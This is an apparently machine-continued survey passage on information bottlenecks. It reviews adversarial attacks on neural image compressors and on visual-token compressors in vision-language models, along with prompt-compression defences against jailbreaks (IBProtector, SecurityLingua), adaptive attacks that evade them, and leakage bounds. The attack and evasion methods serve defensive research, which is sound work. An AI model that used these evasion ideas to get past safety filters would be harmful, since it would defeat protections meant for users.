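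These weaknesses could soon matter outside research because neural compression now has a standard, JPEG AI. *Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI* (2024) tested it and other neural compressors with six attacks on picture quality or file size.

An attack can also shorten the file, so a check for unusually long files would not detect it. When Zhu and colleagues attacked picture quality in the low-quality models, every design sent between 62% and 97% as many bits as before, while PSNR fell by 11% to 18%. They suggest that the attack may smooth the edges of objects, which lowers the estimated entropy.

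### Unfamiliar pictures without an attacker

Natural shift can also raise or lower the rate. *Neural Image Compression* (Lieberman, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2023) tested learned and conventional compressors on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as snow, blur and noise, each at five strengths.

Glass blur can reduce the number of bits a photograph needs at a given quality, even though the compressors trained only on clean photographs. Reconstructions of blurred photographs reached a PSNR of about 48 decibels with less than one bit per pixel, while those of clean photographs reached only about 42 decibels even with more bits. This is likely because blur removes fine detail, which takes many bits to encode. Photographs with added snow gave nearly the same results as clean ones.

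Shot noise, the speckle in pictures taken in low light, was much harder to reproduce. PSNR relative to the noisy picture was in the low 20s at the mildest strength and never exceeded 14 dB at the strongest. Noise strength affected PSNR more than the choice of compressor or the number of bits did.

Lieberman and colleagues explain this using a simplified compressor with only linear layers. When trained on natural images, it keeps coarse and medium detail and discards the finest detail, because natural images vary least there. Much of the noise would therefore never reach the file. They focus more on reconstruction quality than on changes in rate, but the random-noise test in MALICE fits their account. Noise lengthened the files of the six existing designs by at most 1.5% at the lowest quality and by 14% to 38% at the highest, where the compressors keep more fine detail.

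The rate of a VIB classifier can be equally insensitive to unfamiliar inputs. Alemi and colleagues trained a FashionMNIST classifier that passes each picture of clothing through three noisy numbers. As the first section described, its rate separates random noise and handwritten digits from clothing fairly well. Turning the clothing upside down also clearly raised the rate. An upside-down picture had a higher rate than an ordinary one about 90% of the time.

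Mirroring the pictures left to right made little difference except for footwear. Nearly all the shoes in the training data point the same way, so a mirrored shoe is unusual. A mirrored shirt still looks like a shirt, so there is no obvious reason for it to take more bits to encode.

The rate is less useful as an alarm because some unfamiliar pictures have ordinary rates. With a threshold that correctly classified 95% of one group, familiar or unfamiliar, the rate misclassified 10% of the other when the unfamiliar pictures were random noise, 27% when they were digits, 34% when they were upside-down clothes and 73% when they were mirrored clothes. By the same measure, an ordinary classifier with no bottleneck and a standard adjustment to its confidence scores detected noise better than the rate did, but did worse on the other three kinds.

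High rates also occur on ordinary data. Alemi and colleagues tested a similar classifier, with only two numbers in its representation, on 10,000 normal test pictures and their upside-down copies. Of the ten pictures with the highest rates, five were upside down. The other five were normal, including two that each showed two pairs of trousers, both of which the classifier labelled correctly.

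## Can an attacker choose what a fixed-size compressor keeps?

Attacks on learned image compressors can make files larger because file size depends on the picture. Many compressors in language-model systems avoid this problem because a designer sets or targets the output size in advance. But an attacker may still be able to influence what the compressor keeps. Researchers have tested this on compressors that shrink images for vision-language models and on compressors that shorten prompts to protect chatbots.

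### How a model chooses image tokens

A vision-language model answers questions about images. LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the model in many of these tests, cuts each image into 576 patches. Its vision encoder turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that the language model reads alongside the question. This is expensive because the model compares every token with every other, so ten times as many tokens need about a hundred times as many comparisons. Neighbouring patches often look alike, so a compressor can discard most of the tokens and pass on only K of them. *Compression Tells Intelligence* (2026) describes K as an explicit constraint on the interface, since later components never receive more than K tokens. (How many bits K tokens can hold is a matter for the next section.)

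To decide what to keep, the compressor gives each token a score. Most scores come from attention, the weight that a network gives to one token when it computes another. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, study compressors that use

```
score of image token j = average, over chosen question tokens i, of a(i, j)
```

where a(i, j) is the attention from question token i to image token j. The compressor keeps the K tokens with the highest scores. Others use attention inside the vision encoder, which doesn't depend on the question. Some also merge discarded tokens into summaries. With K = 64, for example, a compressor called VisionZip keeps 54 tokens and merges the rest into 10.

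Many of these compressors work on an already trained model without further training. They have no information penalty, so they aren't learned bottlenecks in the strict sense. But their scores come from trained networks, and ordinary training doesn't require the ranking to stay the same when someone alters the image.

Because only the K highest-scoring tokens are kept, a small change in score can replace one token with another. Suppose K is 2 and the scores are 0.30, 0.26, 0.25 and 0.19. Raising the third score by 0.02 moves that token into second place and removes the token that scored 0.26. With 576 tokens sharing the attention, the average score is at most 0.0017, so many tokens are probably close to the cut-off.

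Zhang and colleagues first tested this with random noise on POPE, a set of questions about whether an object appears in a picture. Noise reduced accuracy more when the model used compression, and the extra loss grew as the compressor kept fewer tokens. The noise could have changed how the compressor ranked the tokens or damaged the tokens it kept. To separate these effects, the researchers gave the model the noisy image but made the compressor use the ranking from the clean one. Accuracy returned close to its level on clean images, so most of the loss came from keeping the wrong tokens.

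### Failures that appear only after compression

An attacker can aim for this effect. In *Still There, No Longer Seen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call an altered image a compression-specific failure if the model answers correctly with all the tokens but incorrectly after compression. They count only questions the model answered correctly both with and without compression before the attack, so errors that compression already caused don't inflate the figure.

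Their attack, CIRA, alters each pixel by at most 4/255. It is designed to lower the rank of the tokens that the vision encoder scores as important, raise the rank of the others, and preserve the content of the demoted tokens so the uncompressed model can still use them. The attacker needs access to the vision encoder but doesn't need to know the question, the language model, the compressor or the exact value of K.

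They tested LLaVA on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: POPE, TextVQA (reading text in photographs) and MME (general perception and reasoning). They used four compressors, each keeping 32, 64, 128 or 192 tokens, and reused the same altered image in every setting. On average, the model failed 20.35% of the eligible questions only after compression. Without compression, it failed 6.92% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. The two percentages have slightly different denominators, so they can't be added.

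The failure rate rose from 12.04% with 192 tokens to 28.78% with 32. It also varied between compressors and averaged 31.96% for PruMerge. The table compares CIRA with three earlier attacks in the same tests.

| Attack | Failed only after compression | Failed without compression |
|---|---|---|
| VEAttack | 5.49% | 45.95% |
| CAGE | 5.92% | 50.20% |
| CAA | 3.24% | 3.32% |
| CIRA | 20.35% | 6.92% |

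The middle column understates the overall damage from VEAttack and CAGE, because both make the uncompressed model fail on about half of the questions, and those failures can't count as compression-specific. CIRA is more worrying for a developer who tests the full model but deploys a compressed one, because most of its effect would not appear in the test. Zhang and colleagues add that some systems automatically adjust the number of tokens to their workload. The same altered image could then cause an error only when the system is busy.

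The results were less consistent on the newer models Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, for which Li and colleagues used separate versions of the attack. On POPE and MME, the average rate of compression-specific failures ranged from 3.6% to 10.6%, depending on the model and compressor, and CAGE sometimes did better. On TextVQA, the rate reached 49.72% for Qwen3-VL with VisionZip, but compression alone had already cut that model's accuracy on ordinary TextVQA images from 88.6% to an average of 40.6%, so few developers would want to use that combination.

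### Disagreement about the size of the effect

CAA, the attack Zhang and colleagues developed, mainly changes regions that the model originally rated as unimportant, which raises their rank. It also damages the content of the tokens that survive. They report that the "compression sensitivity gap", their measure of damage specific to compressed inference, averages 47.61% for CAA, compared with 2.36% for earlier attacks. The 47.61% figure is hard to reconcile with the 3.24% in the CIRA tests.

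The two measures differ, and Li and colleagues reused each CAA image across compressors, although CAA works best when the attacker knows the compressor's settings. But this can't fully explain the low average rate, which was only 3.0% even for FastV, the one of the four compressors that discards tokens at the same language model layer CAA targeted. On Qwen3-VL's TextVQA questions, CAA caused compression-specific failures 41.6% of the time with FastV, so the choice of model seems to matter a great deal.

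A third set of tests, from *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gives a figure in between. The researchers limited pixel changes to 2/255. To remove questions that a model can answer by guessing, they chose ones that LLaVA answered correctly with the picture but incorrectly with a black square in its place. For each dataset and compressor, they used the smallest number of tokens that preserved at least 80% of the accuracy on clean images, which is more realistic than testing a badly weakened model.

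Their own attack, FATA, left the uncompressed model with 96.3% of its original accuracy. The compressed model failed on 22.1% of the questions that it had answered correctly before the attack and that the uncompressed model still answered correctly under attack. The figure for CAA was 15.7%. Five of the FATA researchers also worked on CIRA, so the similar headline rates aren't independent confirmation. Even so, all three studies found images that the uncompressed model handles correctly and the compressed model does not. How often this happens depends on the model, the questions and the compressor, so none of the averages reliably predicts the rate for a new system.

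### Swapping the tokens back

Li and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to check whether the choice of tokens caused the failures. They used VisionZip on LLaVA and collected compression-specific failures caused by VEAttack, not by CIRA. For each failure, they held the altered image and the number of tokens fixed, swapped some of the kept tokens for discarded ones, and asked the question again.

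The researchers swapped 7.5% of the tokens that VisionZip keeps individually for discarded ones, which is only two tokens when K is 32. Random swaps corrected 17.4% of the failures. Guided swaps, which used the correct answer to replace the kept tokens that supported it least with the discarded tokens that supported it most, corrected 42.0%. Replacing random kept tokens with the most supportive discarded ones corrected 33.4%, and replacing the least supportive kept tokens with random discarded ones corrected 28.0%.

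This is good evidence that token choice matters, because the guided and random exchanges were the same size and used the same altered image. The guided exchange isn't a practical repair, since it needs the correct answer. A random exchange also worked about one time in six, which suggests that many of these failures were borderline.

More than half of the failures remained, however, perhaps partly because VEAttack damages the tokens themselves. Restoring useful tokens added 20.5 percentage points in the third of cases where their content was closest to the original, and 10.3 in the third where it was most damaged. This pattern wasn't consistent across token budgets, so the researchers treat it only as an association.

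Most of CIRA's effect comes from changing the ranking. When Li and colleagues removed the part of the attack that does this, compression-specific failures on VisionZip fell from 18.22% to 3.68%. When they instead removed the part that preserves the demoted tokens, the rate fell only slightly, to 17.04%, but failures without compression rose from 6.92% to 23.10%.

### A more stable ranking

Li and colleagues defend against this by making the ranking harder to disturb. They rank the tokens in the original image and in three copies shifted by seven pixels, half the width of a patch. They then align the four rankings, average them and keep the K tokens with the best average rank. An important part of the image should rank highly in several views, whereas a token promoted by the attack may rank highly in only one.

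The data fit this idea. With 32 tokens, 88.0% of the tokens that CIRA brought into the selection ranked high enough to be selected in only one of the four views. The defence reduced CIRA's compression-specific failures on VisionZip from 18.22% to 3.39%. The vision encoder must process four images instead of one, but the language model does no extra work.

The researchers then designed an adaptive attack, which changes the ranking in all four views at once. This raised the failure rate under the defence to 12.70%. Without the defence, the adaptive attack caused failures 17.04% of the time, so the defence prevented only about a quarter of those failures, compared with about four-fifths for the original attack. The attacker didn't need larger changes to the image or additional access.

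The defence is still somewhat useful, but 3.39% would have been a misleading estimate of the remaining risk because the original attack wasn't designed to affect the shifted views. Early tests of bottleneck classifiers were misleading in a similar way, because gradient obfuscation weakened the attacks and made the defences look strong.

### Compression can also improve robustness

Discarding tokens can help if it removes harmful ones. Gu, Cui and colleagues tested this in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* (2026) using jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. They argue that image tokens can bypass a language model's safety training when they fit poorly with how the model represents text.

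Their method, OOD-VTP, measures how much attention each image token receives from the second half of the text tokens, and removes the image tokens that receive the least. It does this at a middle layer of the language model, after the text has had a chance to absorb information from the image. They chose the layer and the share of tokens to remove by testing on validation data. The table gives the percentage of jailbreak attempts that Qwen-2.5-VL refused on three benchmarks, where higher is better.

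| Compression method | SafeBench | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.00 | 8.49 | 33.65 | 20.38 |
| FastV | 0.00 | 29.81 | 38.24 | 22.68 |
| PDrop | 4.50 | 20.19 | 38.61 | 21.10 |
| Average pooling | 16.25 | 8.11 | 34.91 | 19.76 |
| VTW | 5.25 | 26.42 | 33.80 | 21.82 |
| OOD-VTP | 31.50 | 30.00 | 39.50 | 33.67 |

OOD-VTP improved refusal on all three benchmarks and raised the average for another model, LLaVA-OneVision, from 15.47% to 24.43%. The other methods had mixed effects. FastV more than tripled refusals on HADES but eliminated them on SafeBench, so its average doesn't show either change. Safety became much worse when Gu and colleagues removed the tokens that fitted best with the text instead of those that fitted worst.

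Compression also helped in one case from the FATA tests. Under CAA, LLaVA's accuracy on the TextVQA questions averaged 81.5% with 192 tokens and 77.4% with all 576. Compression presumably removed some of the tokens that the attack had damaged.

So compression does not always make a model easier to attack. The outcome depends on which tokens remain, and is hard to predict from their number alone. But the jailbreak benchmarks are fixed collections whose images were not designed to defeat OOD-VTP. Since OOD-VTP also selects tokens by attention, an attacker might be able to disturb its ranking too. A fair test would optimise jailbreak images against the pruned model.

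### IBProtector and the price of a word

Prompt compressors face a similar problem, and some developers use them to defend against jailbreaks. Many jailbreak prompts put a harmful request inside a story or add a string of odd characters. If a compressor could remove the story or characters and keep the request, a model with safety training might recognise the request and refuse.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck*, introduced a defence of this kind called IBProtector. A small language model, the extractor, reads the prompt and gives each token t a probability π_t of staying. IBProtector replaces the other tokens with full stops and sends the result to the protected model. During training, it minimises

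```
prediction loss + α · [ Σ_t cost(π_t) + λ · roughness ]

cost(π) = π log(π/r) + (1 − π) log((1 − π)/(1 − r))
```

The prediction loss is low when the shortened prompt leads the protected model to the desired answer, which for a jailbreak is a refusal. A second part of that loss keeps the model's output close to what the full prompt would produce. The roughness term penalizes the extractor for keeping scattered fragments. The compression penalty is the KL divergence between two coin flips, one that keeps the token with probability π and a reference that keeps it with probability r, which is 0.5 by default.

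The usual bottleneck objective penalises the information that the shortened prompt carries about the original. Liu and colleagues replace this penalty with one on the mask, the pattern of kept and removed tokens, partly because the usual penalty can favour uninformative words such as "the". The new penalty is much easier to compute, but it doesn't depend on the content of the kept tokens.

With r = 0.5, keeping a token for certain adds log2(1/0.5), or 1 bit, to the penalty, whether the token is a comma or the word that names a weapon. Removing a token for certain also adds 1 bit, and keeping it with probability 0.5 adds nothing. The penalty therefore doesn't favour short prompts at this setting. By itself, it would make the extractor keep each token with probability 0.5.

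Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and the extractor keeps each one with probability 0.5. The penalty is zero, yet about 50 tokens pass through unchanged. If those tokens were chosen at random from a vocabulary of 32,000, they would carry about 15 bits each, or 750 bits in total. Ordinary text carries fewer bits per token because it is partly predictable, but still more than zero. If the extractor keeps all 100 tokens, the penalty is 100 bits and the entire prompt gets through. So the penalty isn't an upper bound on the information that reaches the protected model, even on the training distribution.

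A smaller r increases the penalty for keeping tokens. At r = 0.1, the penalty is 3.3 bits for keeping a token with certainty and 0.15 bits for removing it, though these values are still the same for every token. When Liu and colleagues lowered r, jailbreaks succeeded less often, but the model also answered fewer harmless questions. A heavily masked prompt can become meaningless, and the model may then reply that it doesn't understand.

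IBProtector may still work as a defence. It is designed to leave the harmful part of a request visible, and it relies on the protected model to refuse it. It works more by editing the request, as it was trained to do, than by hiding information from the model.

### Fixed prompts and an attacker who tries again

The main tests used two automated attacks, PAIR and GCG. PAIR uses a language model to write and revise persuasive prompts, and GCG adds an optimised string of tokens to the request. Liu and colleagues trained the extractor on prompts from both attacks. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot model. Semantic Smooth is an earlier defence that rewrites prompts with a language model.

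| Attack on Vicuna-13B | No defence | Semantic Smooth | IBProtector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed PAIR prompts | 87.5% | 20.0% | 19.2% |
| Fixed GCG prompts | 82.5% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Fixed prompts from three unseen attacks | 88.6% | 49.2% | 18.9% |
| Adaptive PAIR attack | 92.0% | 86.0% | 52.0% |

The third row is the best evidence in IBProtector's favour. Its training did not include AutoDAN, GPTFuzz or ReNeLLM, but it reduced the success rate of these three attacks slightly more than that of the familiar PAIR prompts. On LLaMA-2, another chatbot model, the rate fell from 29.0% to 0.7%. An encoder can therefore generalise well to unfamiliar attacks, despite the reasons for doubt in the previous sections, particularly if those attacks resemble the training attacks in some important way. Here, the new attacks and the training attacks all surround a recognisable request with other text.

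The defence also had little effect on ordinary use. Vicuna answered 96.5% of a sample of general-knowledge questions with IBProtector and 97.8% without it.

In the adaptive test, PAIR could revise its prompts in response to the defended model for up to 20 rounds, with three variants per round. It succeeded on 52.0% of requests with IBProtector, compared with 92.0% without a defence. IBProtector also raised the average number of rounds from 6.1 to 15.6, and it did much better than Semantic Smooth. On LLaMA-2, adaptive attacks succeeded on 36.0% of requests with IBProtector and 52.0% without it.

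The adaptive test used only 50 requests, a different set from the fixed prompts, and the 95% margin of error around 52.0% is roughly 14 percentage points. The difference between 19.2% and 52.0% is therefore only a rough estimate of how much adaptation helps. Easier requests probably don't explain most of the gap, because the undefended rates were similar in the two tests, at 87.5% and 92.0%.

Semantic Smooth performed about as well as IBProtector on fixed PAIR prompts but stopped very few adaptive attacks. PAIR is a fairly general method that revises a prompt by trial and error, but an attacker with a copy of the extractor could search directly for wording that it keeps or removes. The 52.0% figure may therefore understate what such an attacker can achieve.

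### SecurityLingua keeps the original prompt

*SecurityLingua* (Li, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) uses a compressor to pick out the words that express the user's real intention. It adds these words to the system prompt, the instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message. If someone hides a request for a plan to sell illegal goods inside a long detective story, the chatbot receives both a plain statement of that request in the system prompt and the full original message.

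SecurityLingua's compressor therefore guides the chatbot without limiting the information it receives. The compressor's training has no information penalty either. The researchers used other language models to create about 221,000 pairs of long and short requests, both harmless and harmful, and trained a classifier to predict which words to keep.

In tests on LLaMA-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, SecurityLingua reduced the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak from a standard benchmark from 35% to 1%. The success rate of the hardest attack, which improves a prompt by random search, fell from 78–93% to 3–5%. SecurityLingua added about 32 tokens and 25 milliseconds to each request. It caused no refusals on four sets of ordinary test questions, and GPT-4's average score on them rose from 69.7 to 72.0.

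These figures are impressive, and leaving the original message intact avoids one of IBProtector's risks, that the compressor might remove something a legitimate user needs. But the benchmark attacks were not designed to target this compressor. An adaptive attacker would look for a harmful prompt that the compressor summarizes as a harmless intention. The chatbot would then get no warning, and the summary might even wrongly indicate that the prompt is safe.

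Copying a user's words into the system prompt is also dangerous, because chatbots usually give the system prompt more authority than the user's message. Someone who learned which words the classifier keeps could use it to write part of the system prompt. A good adaptive test would check for this as well as for missed warnings.

The results for IBProtector and SecurityLingua come from their own developers, who tested the defences on models from 2023 and early 2024. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to current chatbots, which may recognise an exposed request more reliably but also face stronger automated attackers.

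## Which information limits hold for every input, and what do they cost?

The image compressors in the previous section always pass on K tokens, even if an attacker changes the picture. A fixed number of tokens limits information only if each token can take a limited number of values, and a vision-language model's tokens can take an enormous number. Stricter designs limit the number of bits for every input distribution Q, though they usually handle unusual but legitimate inputs less well.

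### Counting the possible outputs

If an encoder has only K possible outputs, its mutual information is at most log2(K) bits under any Q, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of z, and a variable with K values has at most log2(K) bits of entropy. The door camera has four symbols, so its limit is 2 bits.

A designer can impose the same kind of cap on a neural network with a codebook, which is a fixed list of vectors. The system finds the codebook entry nearest to the vector the network computes and sends only that entry's index. With 1,024 entries, each code takes 10 bits, so 32 codes take 320 bits. Counting possible values gives a cap of about 2.1 million bits for 32 continuous tokens, each made of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits.

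At about 15 bits per text token, the 32 codes can hold 21 tokens of arbitrary text, while the continuous tokens can hold 140,000. An encoder trained to describe pictures probably uses very little of that capacity, but the design doesn't guarantee this.

The 320-bit cap doesn't depend on the encoder's weights, so it would hold even if an attacker had trained the encoder, as long as trusted code looks up the codes. A smooth encoder, by contrast, resists only changes like those that occurred in training.

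Counting also limits the information in compressed image files. If a system refuses to send files longer than L bits, there are fewer than 2^(L+1) possible files, so each carries less than L + 1 bits, including any information conveyed by its length. In the MALICE tests, an attack increased one compressor's average file size from 5 kilobytes to 306. A 10-kilobyte cap would have prevented that, but the system would also have had to refuse very detailed ordinary photographs or encode them again at lower quality.

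The main drawback of a hard cap is that it has to be large enough for the most demanding input the system should still handle well. Under an average limit, a detailed picture can use bits that plain pictures don't need. The camera's cap of 2 bits is more than eight times its training average of 0.24 bits, but with a smaller cap it could not distinguish all four symbols.

### Bounded signals and fixed noise

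A continuous representation can have a limit too, but adding noise is not enough. The noisy number Z = X + noise in an earlier section had infinite capacity because X could be as large as anyone liked. So the designer also has to bound the signal. Suppose an encoder computes d numbers, trusted code clips each to the range from −A to A, and the system adds independent bell-curve noise of variance 1 to each. Then, for every Q,

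```
I_Q(X;Z)  ≤  (d/2) · log2(1 + A²)
```

This follows from a theorem by Xiao and Devadas (2023) in *PAC Privacy*, a framework for publishing results computed from private data. They prove that a signal with covariance matrix Σ carries at most ½·log2 det(I + ΣN⁻¹) bits after Gaussian noise with covariance matrix N is added, where I is the identity matrix. With unit noise, the determinant is at most the product of (1 + variance) over the coordinates. A number between −A and A has variance at most A², which gives the formula.

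With 64 coordinates, the upper bound is 106 bits at A = 3, 32 bits at A = 1 and 0.46 bits at A = 0.1. The true capacity is a little lower. Zhang and Vorobeychik show that the bound is exact only when the signal plus noise follows a normal distribution, and with a clipped signal it never exactly does. But the difference can be small. For one coordinate with A = 1, the bound is 0.5 bits and the capacity is about 0.49.

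A tight cap leaves a very weak signal. To keep the 64 coordinates to a combined total below 1 bit, A must be at most 0.15, so the signal in each coordinate is at most 15% of the noise's standard deviation.

The bound fails if the encoder sets its own noise level, as the usual VIB encoder does by outputting a spread σ as well as a mean μ. With |μ| at most 1 and σ = 0.001, the bound rises from 0.5 bits per coordinate to about 10, and it grows without limit as σ approaches zero. The rate penalty discourages a tiny σ on training inputs, but other inputs don't contribute to the loss.

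An encoder can send information through σ alone. Suppose μ is always 0, but σ is 1 for some inputs and 100 for others. A value of z = 50 then almost certainly came from an input with σ = 100. The designer should therefore fix the noise outside the network or clip σ at both ends. If σ stays between s and S, each coordinate carries at most ½·log2((A² + S²)/s²) bits, which is 1.5 bits for A = 1, s = 0.5 and S = 1.

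The noise also has to be present and unpredictable when the system runs. Fischer and Alemi turned the noise off at test time, which removed the limit. Software usually computes its random numbers from a seed, and a reader who knows the seed can subtract the noise.

### Rejecting inputs with a high rate

A designer who wants to keep an existing encoder can instead have the system compute the rate R(x) of every input before sending anything. If R(x) is at most t bits, the system sends z as usual. Otherwise it sends a "rejected" symbol, which is the same for every input it refuses.

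To find the capacity of this combined system, we can choose any reference distribution we like for the analysis. Take one that gives half its weight to "rejected" and spreads the other half over ordinary representations in proportion to r(z). Halving r(z) adds exactly 1 bit to the rate of an accepted input, so the new rates are

```
accepted x:   KL( p(z|x) || ½ r(z) )  =  R(x) + 1  ≤  t + 1
rejected x:   log2( 1 / ½ )           =  1
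```

No input has a rate above t + 1 bits. An earlier section showed that capacity never exceeds the largest rate, so capacity is also at most t + 1 bits. This bound uses a weight of one half for convenience. The best weight lowers it to log2(2^t + 1) bits, which is 10.001 bits for t = 10.

For the triggered encoder, setting t = 1 makes the system reject every string that begins with 20 ones and send the same symbol for all others. The capacity falls from 80 bits to 1, and only one random string in a million is rejected. For the noisy number, setting t = 10 reduces the capacity from infinite to at most 11 bits.

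Markov's inequality limits how many ordinary inputs the check can reject. Since rates are never negative, the share of training inputs with a rate above t is at most the average rate divided by t. With an average of 2 bits and t = 10 bits, the check rejects at most 20% of training inputs. The actual share is often much smaller. For the noisy number, the bound is 10%, but the check rejects about one training input in 37,000.

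However, the check can reject exactly the inputs that matter. With t = 2 and the reference distribution r(z) fitted to its quiet doorway, the camera would reject only 3% of frames, but these are all the frames that show a resident, a courier or a stranger. A uniform reference distribution would give every frame a rate of 2 bits, so they would all pass. It therefore makes sense to choose r(z) with the check in mind rather than add a threshold to whatever training produced.

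The guarantee assumes that the system computes the rate R(x) exactly. This is easy when the encoder's output and the reference distribution r(z) are both Gaussian, because the rate then has a simple formula. With a more complicated r(z), the system may have to estimate the rate by sampling, and an attacker could look for inputs where the estimate is too low. The reference distribution also has to stay fixed. An image compressor with a hyperprior uses a different one for each image, so the check must also count the side information.

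The guarantee also assumes that information about the input doesn't leak in other ways. An error message that reports R(x) would leak some, as would a response time that varies with the input. The most serious leak might be a fallback that passes every rejected input to a component with no bottleneck.

### Limits on a single disclosure

R(x) is an average over the encoder's noise, so the check can miss a rare disclosure. For example, a name-and-shame encoder that publishes a 100-bit secret once in a thousand times passes the check easily, because the rate for every input is only 0.1 bits.

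Privacy researchers have several measures that either don't depend on how common each input is or apply to one output at a time. In the table, p_P(z) is the overall probability of output z when the inputs come from P, and sums become integrals for continuous outputs.

| Measure | Formula, in bits | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case mutual information (capacity) | max over Q of I_Q(X;Z) | Average information under the worst input distribution |
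| Maximal leakage | log2 Σ_z max_x p(z\|x) | Largest improvement in the chance of guessing any function of the input |
| Pointwise maximal leakage of z | log2 max_x [ p(z\|x) / p_P(z) ] | Largest improvement from seeing one particular output |
| Local differential privacy | log2 of the largest p(z\|x) / p(z\|x′) over all x, x′ and z | How strongly any output can favour one input over another |

Duchi and colleagues treat worst-case mutual information as a game between an adversary, who chooses the input distribution to maximize what the noisy data reveal, and the owners of the data, who choose the noise to minimize it. The noisy data must stay correct on average so that someone can learn from them.

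Randomised response, a survey method that goes back to Stanley Warner in the 1960s, is a simple example of local differential privacy. Suppose each person answers an embarrassing yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 75% and lies otherwise. Either response is then at most three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, and vice versa. This is a limit of log2(3), or 1.58 bits, and it lets everyone plausibly deny that their response was true.

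Pointwise maximal leakage depends on P. If half the people in the survey have the trait, either answer has a leakage of 0.58 bits. If only 1% have it, a "yes" has a leakage of 1.56 bits, because it raises the estimated probability from 1% to nearly 3%. As the trait becomes rarer, the leakage of a "yes" approaches 1.58 bits. Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues (2025) explain in *Privacy Mechanism Design based on Empirical Distributions* that, in general, a limit on pointwise maximal leakage for all distributions is equivalent to local differential privacy. They also cite the interpretation that, with a limit of 3 bits, no output can fully disclose a feature of the input whose most likely value has a probability below 1 in 8.

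The next table lists the measures for four encoders, in bits. The pointwise column gives the largest value over all outputs when every input is equally likely.

| Encoder | Capacity | Maximal leakage | Pointwise maximal leakage | Local differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey with 75% true answers | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| −1 or 1, plus unit bell-curve noise | 0.49 | 0.75 | 1 | infinite |
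| Name-and-shame, 100-bit secret | 0.1 | 90 | 100 | infinite |
| Triggered encoder | 80 | 80 | 100 | infinite |

The measures become stricter from left to right. Counting the possible outputs gives a hard cap on the first two, so 32 codes have a maximal leakage of at most 320 bits. But a noiseless encoder satisfies local differential privacy only if it gives every input the same output. Adding Gaussian noise isn't enough either, because an extreme value of z can be more likely under one input than another by any factor.

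Local differential privacy therefore seems a poor fit for an encoder that must pass on a useful description, since it requires all inputs to look much alike in the output. It also means that learning needs much more data. If α is the limit in nats, Duchi and colleagues find that n private observations in a d-dimensional problem are worth roughly n·α²/d ordinary ones. With α = 0.5 and 100 dimensions, a million private observations are worth about 2,500 ordinary ones, up to a constant factor.

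A small change to the rejection rule gives a limit on maximal leakage instead. After drawing z, the system computes log2(p(z|x)/r(z)) and sends "rejected" if the result is above t. Every ordinary output z then has a probability of at most 2^t·r(z), whatever the input. The maximum probabilities of these outputs sum to at most 2^t, and "rejected" adds at most 1. The maximal leakage is therefore at most log2(2^t + 1) bits, and so is the capacity.

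With t = 10, this rule stops name-and-shame completely, because a published secret has a log-ratio of 100 bits. It can reject somewhat more of the ordinary inputs, because an input with a low rate may still produce an unusual z. Negative log-ratios lower the average by at most 0.53 bits, so the rule rejects at most a fraction (average rate + 0.53)/t of training inputs, or about 25% with an average rate of 2 bits and t = 10.

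### The price of covering every distribution

Xiao and Devadas argue for giving up worst-case limits. PAC (probably approximately correct) Privacy starts from a known distribution P of private data and limits how often an adversary can succeed at a chosen task, such as working out whether someone's record was in a dataset. To enforce this limit, the data's owner adds enough noise to keep the mutual information, computed under P, below a budget.

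The clearest example uses the 60,000 small photographs of CIFAR-10. The owner includes each photograph with probability one half, adds up the chosen photographs and publishes the sum divided by 30,000. Noise fitted to this distribution keeps the mutual information below 1 nat with an average length of 0.28. A worst-case method based on differential privacy needs an average length of 17.7, 63 times as much. Even that calculation relies on the photographs being chosen independently and on each one having only a small effect on the average. Without such facts, the general worst-case bound would require noise of about 2,200.

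The gap arises because the average picture varies much more in some directions than in others, so fitted noise can be small where the result hardly varies. If λ_j is the variance along direction j, a typical noise length of Σ√λ_j is enough for a budget of half a nat. Noise that covers every distribution has to be large in all d directions. For results of length up to r and a small budget v, its length grows in proportion to r·√d/√v.

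Xiao and Devadas also argue that worst-case proofs are often out of reach. Setting worst-case noise requires knowing how far a change to one training example can move the weights, and nobody has a general answer for this kind of training. The distribution-specific method needs no such analysis, because the owner can rerun the training on many random samples and measure how much the weights vary. They trained a small network with 24,790 weights on a random half of MNIST and published the weights with noise of length 3.7. Accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 93.5%, and the mutual information was again below 1 nat.

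The paper acknowledges that its method doesn't work when the owner cannot sample from P, and that worst-case limits need no assumption about P. As a remedy, it proposes that the owner choose a random subset of the data, as in both examples. The randomness then comes from the owner's choices, so the owner knows P and no outsider can change it.

A deployed bottleneck has no such protection, because users and attackers choose its inputs. The argument for fitted noise is therefore strong for publishing statistics from a fixed dataset but weak for a boundary that must withstand chosen inputs.

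### Designing for an estimated distribution

Grosse and colleagues look for a compromise between knowing P exactly and assuming nothing about it. They estimate P from m samples of a variable with N possible values, then consider every distribution within a distance β of the estimate, measured by adding up the differences in probability. The radius depends on the chance δ that the true P lies outside. If a mechanism has a pointwise maximal leakage of at most ε nats under the estimate, its leakage anywhere inside the radius is at most ε′, where

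```
β  = √( (2/m) · ( ln(2^N − 2) − ln δ ) )
ε′ = ε − ln( 1 − β·e^ε / 2 )
```

Suppose there are 10 possible values, the limit under the estimate is 1 bit, and the chance of failure is one in a billion. With 10,000 samples the limit rises to 1.11 bits, and with 100,000 it rises to 1.03. The theorem requires the rarest value to have a probability above β/2, which is 3.7% with 10,000 samples and 1.2% with 100,000.

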